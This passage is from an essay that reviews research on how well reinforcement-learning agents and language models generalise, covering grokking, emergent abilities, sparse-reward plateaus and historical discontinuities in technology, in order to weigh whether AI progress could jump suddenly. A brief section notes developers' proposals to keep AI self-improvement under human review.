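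With limited compute, the feedback loop also needs higher returns. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software doubles AI labour but multiplies the pace of research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. The true threshold is probably lower, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. The gain is smaller for experiments that must be as large as the biggest training runs.

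Some ideas do need large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little, or do harm, in small models but help a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times the computation. Estimates of r based on past progress could therefore be too high, since some of the apparent gain from new ideas came from growing hardware. Davidson expects the error to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for hardware to grow between measurements. He also asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

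### Harder ideas and weak judgement

Fields of research tend to use up their easy ideas first. The model already allows for this, since a lower r means that each improvement takes more work than the last. But r needn't stay constant. It could be 2 while automated researchers work through a backlog of ideas that people never had time to test, and fall below 1 once the backlog is gone. In that case, progress would accelerate for a year and then slow down. This would close the human generalisation gap only if the backlog contained the necessary ideas.

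Another objection is that AI systems are better at answering research questions than at choosing them. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find deep new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, without this ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less, because companies want methods that work and care little about theory. His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and a friend of his at an AI company argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistence and wide reading might have been enough to invent it.

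The expense of testing ideas in AI research weakens the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a proof cheaply, so an AI system can try thousands of bad approaches and lose little. An idea for training large models may look useless until someone spends a large sum testing it, so choosing which ideas to fund matters more. If those choices take up a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't help with them, research would be at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. That would still fit ten years of work into one, which is enough for the third view if ten years of ordinary research would have closed the gap.

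Developers may also slow the loop on purpose. Pachocki proposed that they agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wrote that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. If people had to review each new generation of models before it could work on the next, the loop could not run faster than the reviews.

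## How well agents trained by reinforcement learning generalise

A crucial idea is more likely to be missing if the generalisation gap has stayed wide despite years of work than if it has shrunk a little with each improvement in training. Experiments with games mostly show the gap shrinking gradually. The evidence on language-model agents is more mixed.

### New levels of a familiar game

Witty and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, starting every game from the same position, then tested it on altered boards that it couldn't have encountered in training. On some of these boards the agent mostly stood still and often lost without filling a single line. It also consistently overestimated the reward it was about to earn. Extra training made it slightly worse on the altered boards, but starting each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled its reward on them. Much of the problem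 was therefore that its training experience had been too narrow.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin, and used a program to generate as many levels as they wanted. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, gave each agent the same total amount of play, and tested them on new levels.

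| Training levels | Training levels solved (%) | New levels solved (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |

Each doubling of the number of levels, from 500 to 4,000, narrowed the gap by five or six points, with no sign of a threshold. Agents needed more variety to generalise to new mazes. They solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, and needed 128,000 to solve 99%.

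A better network also helped, without more training levels. The table shows the better of two designs. With 500 training levels, the older design solved 71% of new levels and the newer one solved 80%. To solve 88% of new levels, the older design needed 16,000 training levels, while the newer one needed between 1,000 and 2,000. Changing the design therefore helped about as much as training on ten times as many levels. The sudden view predicts an improvement of this kind on a far larger scale.

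*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and larger networks generalised better. Some agents also trained on levels that always came in the same order, much as in older benchmarks. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

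In all these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. A person who has finished ten levels of a game can usually finish the eleventh, so agents still generalised much less well than people.

### New games in a familiar world

DeepMind went on to vary the games as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the landscape, objects and each player's goal. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve. It also did well at versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never played.

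"Some reward" is a low bar, because an agent only has to meet its goal for one of the 900 time steps in a game. On hand-designed tasks, the agent's average score was at least 65% of the best possible. As well as providing varied tasks, the system had to keep choosing ones that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent. Without this selection, performance fell by about 65% in one experiment.

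*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent that could learn a new game while playing it. The researchers added hidden rules to XLand, such as one that turns two objects into a third when they come close together. AdA played each new game several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could remember its earlier attempts. It typically tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated it faster in later attempts. On 30 held-out games, its scores improved about as quickly as those of human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

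This is quite strong evidence that quick learning does not need a specially designed algorithm. AdA learned its method of experimenting through ordinary training on a very wide range of games, and the method improved gradually as the researchers used larger networks, longer memories and 25 billion training tasks instead of 200 million.

But AdA's main version needed an extremely long training run of 100 billion steps, or about 400 years of play if each step is one of the 7.5 observations it receives per second. Its failures also reflected gaps in that training. People could solve a game in which they had to use one object to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in XLand. AdA had learned how to learn XLand games, which is a much narrower ability than learning new tasks in general.

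### Why the best policy in training can fail elsewhere

Some of the difficulty arises because the policy that does best in training may not be the best one in new environments. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In its training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so it also learns to stop peeking. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by peeking, even though peeking was the worse policy in every training zoo.

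Limited training leaves the robot unable to tell which of many possible worlds it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this situation an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an RL problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. The best policy π for new environments is the one that maximises

Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

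where D is the agent's training experience, M is an environment consistent with it, P(M | D) is the probability of that environment, and J_M(π) is the return that π would earn there. Standard RL instead looks for the policy that earns most in the training environments, as if there were no others.

A guessing game shows how much these two policies can differ. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its name until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. In training it learns the right name for every picture, so it never needs a second guess. Now suppose it sees a new picture, which is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and the game stops after 100 guesses.

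- An agent that always says "shirt" loses 100 points a fifth of the time, or 20 points on average.
- An agent that tries "coat" after "shirt" fails loses one point a fifth of the time, or 0.2 on average.
- An agent that can't remember its last guess does best by choosing at random, saying "shirt" two thirds of the time. It loses about 0.8 points on average.

All three can have perfect training scores. When Ghosh and colleagues ran a game like this, a standard RL agent repeated the same wrong guess every time. They also proved that, in the worst case, a policy that is best in training can do arbitrarily worse in new environments than the best policy for them.

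This seems to support the sudden view because it identifies something that standard RL leaves out, but the remedies so far have brought moderate gains. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalised them for disagreeing. Their method clearly beat a standard one on three Procgen games and matched it on a fourth. Memory also helps, because an agent that remembers its failed guesses can rule them out, as AdA did with combinations of objects.

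### When similar environments don't help

In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked how similar environments must be for an agent to generalise efficiently. They considered environments that had very similar rewards and responded identically to each action. An agent could solve any one of them quickly, and a single policy was optimal from the starting point in all of them. They proved that finding a good general policy can still take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With two choices at each of 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ routes, or about a million billion, and the agent may have to try a large share of them.

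Finding a policy that works in every environment is hard because each environment can also have good routes of its own. An agent that solves one environment may therefore learn a route that fails in others. Malik and colleagues showed that the problem becomes manageable if the shared policy is nearly the best from every state, including those the agent reaches by mistake. The agent can then choose actions by averaging their estimated values over a sample of environments. The proof covers only environments where an action always has the same result.

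These are worst cases, like the hash-like environments in the comparison with ciphers. People would fail in them too, so the theorem can't explain why people generalise better than machines. It does show that no learning algorithm can generalise efficiently across every set of environments that look alike.

### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Much of the RL training for language models uses mathematics and code, which suit verifiable rewards. If this training teaches general reasoning, it should also help with other subjects.

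*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether a model could handle a small rule change in a card game. The model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15%, while training it to imitate worked solutions lowered the rate to 3.4%. RL generalised much better than imitation, but its gain was small given how slightly the rule had changed.

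Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little in other areas. The team then tuned one model on mathematics alone, using RL for some versions and imitation for others. The RL versions also improved in other subjects, while the imitation versions often lost general abilities. Imitation may therefore explain some of the poor transfer in published models.

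*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) compared the effects of RL across six domains. Models got better at mathematics, code and science even when the RL came from a different domain. For logic puzzles, simulation and tables, they needed RL in the same domain to improve much. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, and the other three are rarer. This suggests that RL often makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, which would limit how far the benefits can spread to other domains.

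RL improves language-model agents less in held-out environments than in the ones they trained in, which fits this explanation. Only part of the improvement carries over, and how much depends on what the model learned before RL began.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew a harsher conclusion in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. As an example of their failures, he said a model might fix one bug but introduce another, then fix the second but bring back the first.

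Sutskever's explanation was partly about how companies choose training tasks. Pretraining uses all the text available, but RL needs environments that someone has to design, and he suspected that designers took inspiration from the tests they wanted a new model to do well on. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

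Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But like Byrnes, he pointed to skills too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, in his case mathematics and programming, and concluded that people may simply have a better learning algorithm. He said he had opinions about the principle behind it but couldn't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He also allowed that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which could make matching people harder.

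His argument from mathematics and programming is good evidence that the human advantage is broad, but weaker evidence that one principle explains it. People learn to program using language, memory, patience and a sense of when they are getting stuck, and several of these had a long time to evolve.

### Missing data or missing transfer

A model that fails at something new may lack the necessary information, or it may have the information and fail to use it. More training data would fix the first problem, but the second is closer to what Sutskever had in mind.

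An unfamiliar programming language could help to separate them. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of exercises in Python, but only 10% of them in a language the testers have just invented, even with the manual. The low score alone doesn't show a failure of transfer, since the model has never practised the new notation. The testers could ask it to solve each exercise in Python first and then translate the answer. If it scores 80% this way, it already knew the method and enough of the language, but hadn't combined them without help. If it still fails, they could give it practice exercises and count how many it needs. An experienced programmer might need 20, so a model that needed 20,000 would have a large human generalisation gap, even if it ended up with a perfect score.

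Without such controls, poor results in rare languages are ambiguous, as is AdA's trouble with tools, which could be due to a lack of examples. The CoinRun comparison is easier to interpret because both network designs were trained on the same 500 levels. The nine-point difference in their scores on new levels came from how they learned from those levels, so developers have been able to improve transfer without adding data.

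### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, are meant to measure reasoning on problems that a system hasn't seen before. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to RL because it puts the system in small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%.

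By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run cost $26,000 and used ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). ARC Prize's December results, given in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), include a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's adapter. They also include the separate competition, where the best entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

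Sutskever's claim looks much too strong for problems like these. A system that works out an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person has nearly closed the gap with people in that kind of game. But it had vastly more training than any person has had, so the result is better evidence about how models now use what they have learned than about how efficiently they learned it.

The harness also makes the result harder to interpret. The model's weights were the same in both September runs, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. If engineers built that software with this kind of game in mind, they did some of the generalising. The whole system can reasonably get the credit if the software would help equally with any unfamiliar task, just as people get credit for work they do with a notebook. Testing the same harness on a very different kind of game would help settle which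 is the case.

The rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months was fast, but it isn't clear that it was a discontinuity in generalisation, because the test was new and had no earlier trend to compare it with. Developers also knew the test's format by then and could train on similar games, though not on the hidden ones. The harness result also shows that a score can rise sharply without a new learning algorithm.

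### Ordinary work

Puzzles and games are short and self-contained, unlike most jobs. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

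This is the pattern Sutskever described. Two models with similar test results differed by 17 points on work that neither company could easily have trained for. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking their own work.

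The study doesn't show how much of the shortfall is a failure to generalise. Good work at Epoch depends partly on local knowledge, such as which questions its readers care about, and a talented new employee would lack some of this too. Results also varied by task, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. "None met the standard" makes the models sound further behind than a score of 82% does. If a future model gained 18 points evenly across the tasks, it would go from meeting the standard on none of them to meeting it on all.

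### Learning on the job

New employees are seldom fully useful in their first week, but they become so by learning from their work. Patel suggested to Sutskever that people who join Sutskever's company probably start to contribute as much as they cost after about six months. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so six months of work doesn't change the model itself, though it can use what is in its instructions and notes.

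Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, thinks this is the central mistake. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that an intelligent agent should learn continually from the results of its own actions, with no separate training period. He also said that researchers have no reliable automatic method for getting an agent to apply what it learns in one situation to others. In his view, when a network generalises well, it is often because people adjusted its training until it did.

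Continual learning is difficult because standard networks gradually lose their ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues, led by Shibhansh Dohare, demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. It reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler linear model. The team largely prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units. This maintained the network's original learning speed but did not increase it.

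AdA and the ARC-AGI-3 results weaken Sutton's case somewhat, because both show systems learning from experience while their weights stay fixed. A memory or a file of notes can do some of what he wants from continual learning. But AdA had to remember only a few minutes of play. A model that works for months has to decide what to record, find it again at the right time, and turn some of it into skill. A person can't learn to play the violin just by reading notes about it, even perfect ones. The Epoch results at least suggest that present systems don't yet overcome these limits.

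Sutskever agrees with Sutton about the goal. He pictures a superintelligence as something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn any job, and he expects its release to include a period of trial and error. Such a learner could still change the world quickly. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they learned, which people can't do. If 10,000 copies each spent six months in a different job, the combined model would have 5,000 years of experience, even if no copy learned faster than a person.

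## Sudden changes during training and with scale

In the CoinRun experiments, scores on new levels rose steadily as agents trained on more levels, but those scores were measured only after each agent had finished training. During training, a single network sometimes makes no progress on new examples for a long time and then improves rapidly. Some abilities of language models also seem to appear only above a certain size. Real thresholds would make a sudden gain in generality more plausible, but some apparent thresholds come from how researchers plot or score their results.

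### Grokking

The best-known example comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. One task was division, where x ÷ y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. The full division table modulo 97 has 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them and had to fill in the rest. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the structure from the table alone.

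The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of its weights. It did little better than guessing on the other entries until about step 100,000, then improved until it was almost perfect by close to a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. Anyone who stopped the run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. This gives some support to the worry behind the comparison with ciphers, that researchers may give up on a method that works.

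Grokking was most pronounced when the network had barely enough data. When it trained on more of the table, its accuracy on new entries lagged less behind its accuracy on the training entries. It needed far more steps when it had less data. On a related task, when the network was training on 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point less data lengthened training by 40 to 50%. If that pattern held, five points less would take five to eight times as many steps. The network can therefore learn from less data, as people do, but only by going over the same examples many more times. On some tables, it failed to generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised the training entries, even when they made up 95% of the table.

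### What happens inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network adds numbers modulo 113 after grokking. It treats each number as a rotation. To add 100 and 20, it turns 100/113 of the way round a circle and then another 20/113. This adds up to one full turn and 7/113 of another, so the answer is 7. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

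cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training examples. It then gradually builds the rotation method while still relying on memory. In the last phase, called cleanup, weight decay (a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero) removes the memorised answers. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on new examples became perfect only during cleanup, after the network had learned the general method. Until then, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised answers drowned out the correct answers from the general method.

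Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure progress inside the network before its test accuracy improved. But they had to work out the finished network's method before they could define these measures, so someone watching the first such run wouldn't have known what to look for. The measures also apply only to modular addition.

### Is grokking sudden?

A commenter beneath *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* objects that grokking only looks abrupt because Power and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 100,000 steps to a million is the same as from 1 step to 10. On a linear axis, the flat period would take up about the first tenth of the graph, and the rise would spread over much of the rest. The commenter puts the start of the rise even earlier, about 3% of the way through training.

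The objection is right about the speed of the rise, but it doesn't explain the delay. The network still took about 100 times as long to start generalising as it took to memorise. This result doesn't show how common such delays are. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and data about molecules, but the effect was weaker on these and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

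### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

An emergent ability is a skill on which smaller models score near zero and larger ones score well above zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. It also summarises an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that many of these jumps come from how the skill is scored. As in the 100-step example from Shah and colleagues, the completion rate can appear to jump while accuracy per step rises smoothly.

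Suppose a task has 50 steps, any one mistake makes the whole task fail, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. This is the multiplying formula from the comparison with ciphers, with 50 equal parts.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
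| 97% | 48.5 | 21.8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the number of completed tasks rises more than 100-fold.

This kind of scoring makes the curve steep but still continuous. If the first model made mistakes on 10% of steps and each new model halved that rate, the share of completed tasks would go from 0.5% to 7.7%, 28%, 53% and 73%. A researcher who tested only the first and fourth models would see success go from almost nothing to more than half, and would miss the rise in between that testing every model would show.

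Finer scoring doesn't remove every threshold. An appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports three tasks on which the jump remained even when models got credit for partly correct answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on multiple-choice exams began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, even when measured by the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of the number of right answers. This is a bend in the curve, a weaker effect than a leap to mastery. The result also suggests that pretraining loss could help predict when an ability will appear, provided someone already knows the loss at which it begins.

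Chance may explain other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained networks to add, using different random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If the chance of landing in the good cluster rose smoothly with network size, a researcher who trained one network of each size would still see a jump at some size.

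A user may not care whether the underlying skill improved smoothly. If a company asks an agent to move its accounts to new software, 45 correct steps out of 50 could be worse than none, because somebody has to find the five mistakes. For this user, the rise in success rate from 0.5% to 60% is a real jump in usefulness. A programmer whose tests show where the mistakes are may save hours even with the weaker agent. All-or-nothing scores are therefore most realistic where mistakes are hard to find. Accuracy per step is still useful for forecasting the jump, since it improves first.

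### Learning that stalls under sparse reward

One cause of long plateaus is specific to RL. Many tasks give a sparse reward, which comes only at the end and only for success, so a beginner rarely gets anything to learn from. *RL Perceptron* (Nishil Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Physical Review X*) analysed a version of this problem simple enough to solve exactly. A "student" network makes a series of left-or-right choices. A "teacher" network defines the correct ones, but the student never sees them. In the strictest version, the student gets a reward only if every choice is correct. With 12 choices, a student that guesses succeeds on average once in 4,096 attempts.

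The student's progress depends on its overlap with the teacher, written ρ, which is 0 when their weights are unrelated and 1 when they point in the same direction. The chance of a single correct choice is

P = 1 − arccos(ρ) ÷ π

and the chance of a reward is P¹². At an overlap of 0.59, the student makes 70% of its choices correctly but gets a reward in only 1.4% of attempts. At 0.95, it makes 90% correctly and gets a reward in 28%. Its expected reward therefore stays nearly flat and then climbs rapidly, and the plateau is longer when the series has more choices.

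The scoring effect explains part of this. But the student learns only from attempts that earn a reward, so it also learns faster as it succeeds more often. A student with 90% accuracy earns rewards more than 1,000 times as often as one that guesses. The hidden skill itself therefore improves at an increasing rate, which strict test scoring alone wouldn't cause.

The researchers could shorten the plateau by rewarding series that were mostly correct, but this made the student less accurate in the end. They found a similar trade-off in a modified version of the Procgen game Bossfight, where agents with four lives learned faster than agents with one life but eventually did worse. Each network learned a single task. The student's progress showed in the overlap before it showed in its rewards, but calculating the overlap requires the teacher's weights, and a real task has no teacher.

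*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden changes in the behaviour of a deep network that controls a mouse in a small grid. The mouse has to reach some cheese, which is often in the top-left corner. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each strategy lasted a long time before the network switched quickly to the next.

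Their theory explains this as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. An idealised learner keeps a simple, worse policy until it has had n attempts' worth of experience, where

n ÷ ln n = Δλ ÷ ΔG

Here Δλ is how much more complex the better policy is, and ΔG is how much more reward it earns on average. If Δλ is 100 and ΔG is 0.1, the switch comes after about 9,100 attempts. It is still unclear how closely ordinary RL follows this idealised process. In the experiment, which also used a single task, the estimated complexity averaged about 28 for the first strategy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. The estimate rose at the same time as performance, so it did not predict the jumps.

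### Sudden gains in language models

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest jumps in RL for language models. The team used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a new programming notation for the solutions. On one kind of puzzle, a model with four billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. RL with an all-or-nothing reward didn't help, because there was no success to reinforce. The team then trained the model with credit for each test its programs passed, before switching back to the strict reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the model suddenly learned to solve nearly all the puzzles of that kind, including ones kept out of training.

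Partial credit started the process but poorly predicted what would follow. When the team used it throughout, the score levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. On a harder kind of puzzle, the same warm-up never produced a complete solution. More generally, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that reward curves in RL are hard to forecast from a run's logs.

In another experiment, the same team trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training set mixed six kinds of problem, such as rotating containers, gravity and several balls at once. After almost no success for about 200 steps, the model's success rate on the mixture jumped to about 70%. The team then tested it on new problems:

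| Type of test problem | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Harder still | 15–50% |
| Hardest | Below 10% |
| New combinations of the trained skills | 60–70% |
| Motion that needs a new kind of solution | Near zero |

This jump occurred on more than one task, and the 60–70% is impressive because scores on combined skills were near zero before RL. But the benefit shrank as problems got harder, and it almost disappeared when the model needed a different idea.

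*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), presents a theory suggesting that such plateaus depend heavily on the choice of training problems. If a training set contains problems of every length, success on shorter ones soon makes slightly longer ones possible, and progress is steady. If the set jumps from short problems to very long ones, the model masters the short ones and then seems to stall. Practice on the short problems keeps improving its internal calculations, but the improvement isn't visible until the model can start solving the long ones. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

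Developers can therefore prevent some jumps by adding problems of intermediate difficulty, if they are the right kind. In the Manufactoria experiments, practice on a related pattern-matching puzzle led to near mastery of the target puzzles, but practice on a number puzzle of about the same difficulty did not.

### Predicting which runs will take off

The best prediction of a jump comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on a text game with obstacles such as locked chests. A key opens a normal chest 80% of the time. A few chests have changed locks, so they open only with another tool, such as a hammer. If 5% of locks have changed, two failures with the key raise the chance of a changed lock to 57%, and the player should switch tools. The researchers made this switch rare in the games the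 models first learned from, then tried to teach it with RL across nine obstacle-tool pairs.

In 138 of 210 runs, the model did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine pairs. In 53 runs it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 did it learn to on some but not all. In one run, the model learned to switch on a pair even though it had never tried that pair's alternative tool during RL. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one keeps failing.

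As in MiMo's training, each model made a group of attempts at every problem. It could learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt switched and won. Before RL began, the researchers used the starting model to calculate the expected number of such groups in a run. Switching took off in one run in ten when that number was about 10, in half of runs when it was 35, and in nine in ten when it was 80.

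The number of groups matters, not just the number of attempts. Suppose that 5% of chests have changed locks, that one in 50 attempts at these chests wins with the hammer, and that a run has 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4, the run has 1,280 groups at changed chests, and about 99 of them contain a win. With groups of 256, it has only 20. Nearly all of these contain a win, but 20 is too few to make success likely. In the actual experiment, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

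The count also showed that some runs seemed unable to learn the switch only because they had too little practice. At one level of rarity, no run learned it with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much, almost exactly as predicted from the count. However, the models were tiny, and the figure of 35 applies only to this game and training method. A researcher also has to know which action to count, which is easy in a game with a hammer and a chest but hard for a reasoning strategy that nobody has thought of.

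### From one skill to general ability

A system can learn every skill suddenly and still improve smoothly overall. If it learns 1,000 equally important skills at different times, each all at once, then each one raises its average score by a tenth of a percentage point. Language models may work somewhat like this. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different abilities go through grokking at different times during large-scale pretraining. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) mentions a theory that models learn separate skills in order of how often the data require them, most common first.

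General ability would jump only if many tasks depended on the same missing skill. The switching rule was such a skill for nine pairs of obstacle and tool, but the researchers had built all nine on the same pattern. A more important candidate is the ability to notice one's own mistakes. If an agent that gets 90% of steps right learns to catch and correct nine tenths of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99%, and its success on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to about 60%. If it could do this in every field, this one skill would make it far more useful almost everywhere. But spotting a mistake in a tax return takes knowledge of tax, and spotting one in a bridge design takes knowledge of engineering, so agents might learn the skill one field at a time.

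These experiments also kept the learning algorithm fixed while the network's weights changed, whereas the sudden view is mostly about researchers finding a new algorithm. But they show that a working method can look hopeless for a long time, and that easier versions of a task can remove the plateau. The ability to learn as people do has plenty of easier versions. For example, an agent can practise learning a new game in minutes before it tries to learn a new job in weeks. AdA's progress at learning new games in minutes was gradual.

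## Jumps in the history of AI and other technologies

People who expect agents to suddenly generalise have in mind an advance that puts the whole field years ahead of its past trend. This is bigger than a network suddenly learning modular division, which affects nothing outside its own training run. Such advances have happened in other technologies, though not often. Most of the best-known breakthroughs in AI were equivalent to no more than a few years of progress at the earlier rate, and the fast progress since 2024 looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump.

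### A survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to find and measure such advances. AI Impacts started with inventions that people consider revolutionary, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and found more by searching online and offering a bounty for suggestions. For each one, it looked for a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day. This produced 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. AI Impacts then measured every discontinuity in each trend.

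They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a hundred. Most of these were departures from trends so patchy or erratic that a large departure wasn't remarkable. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were larger than a century. Ten events caused these 14:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
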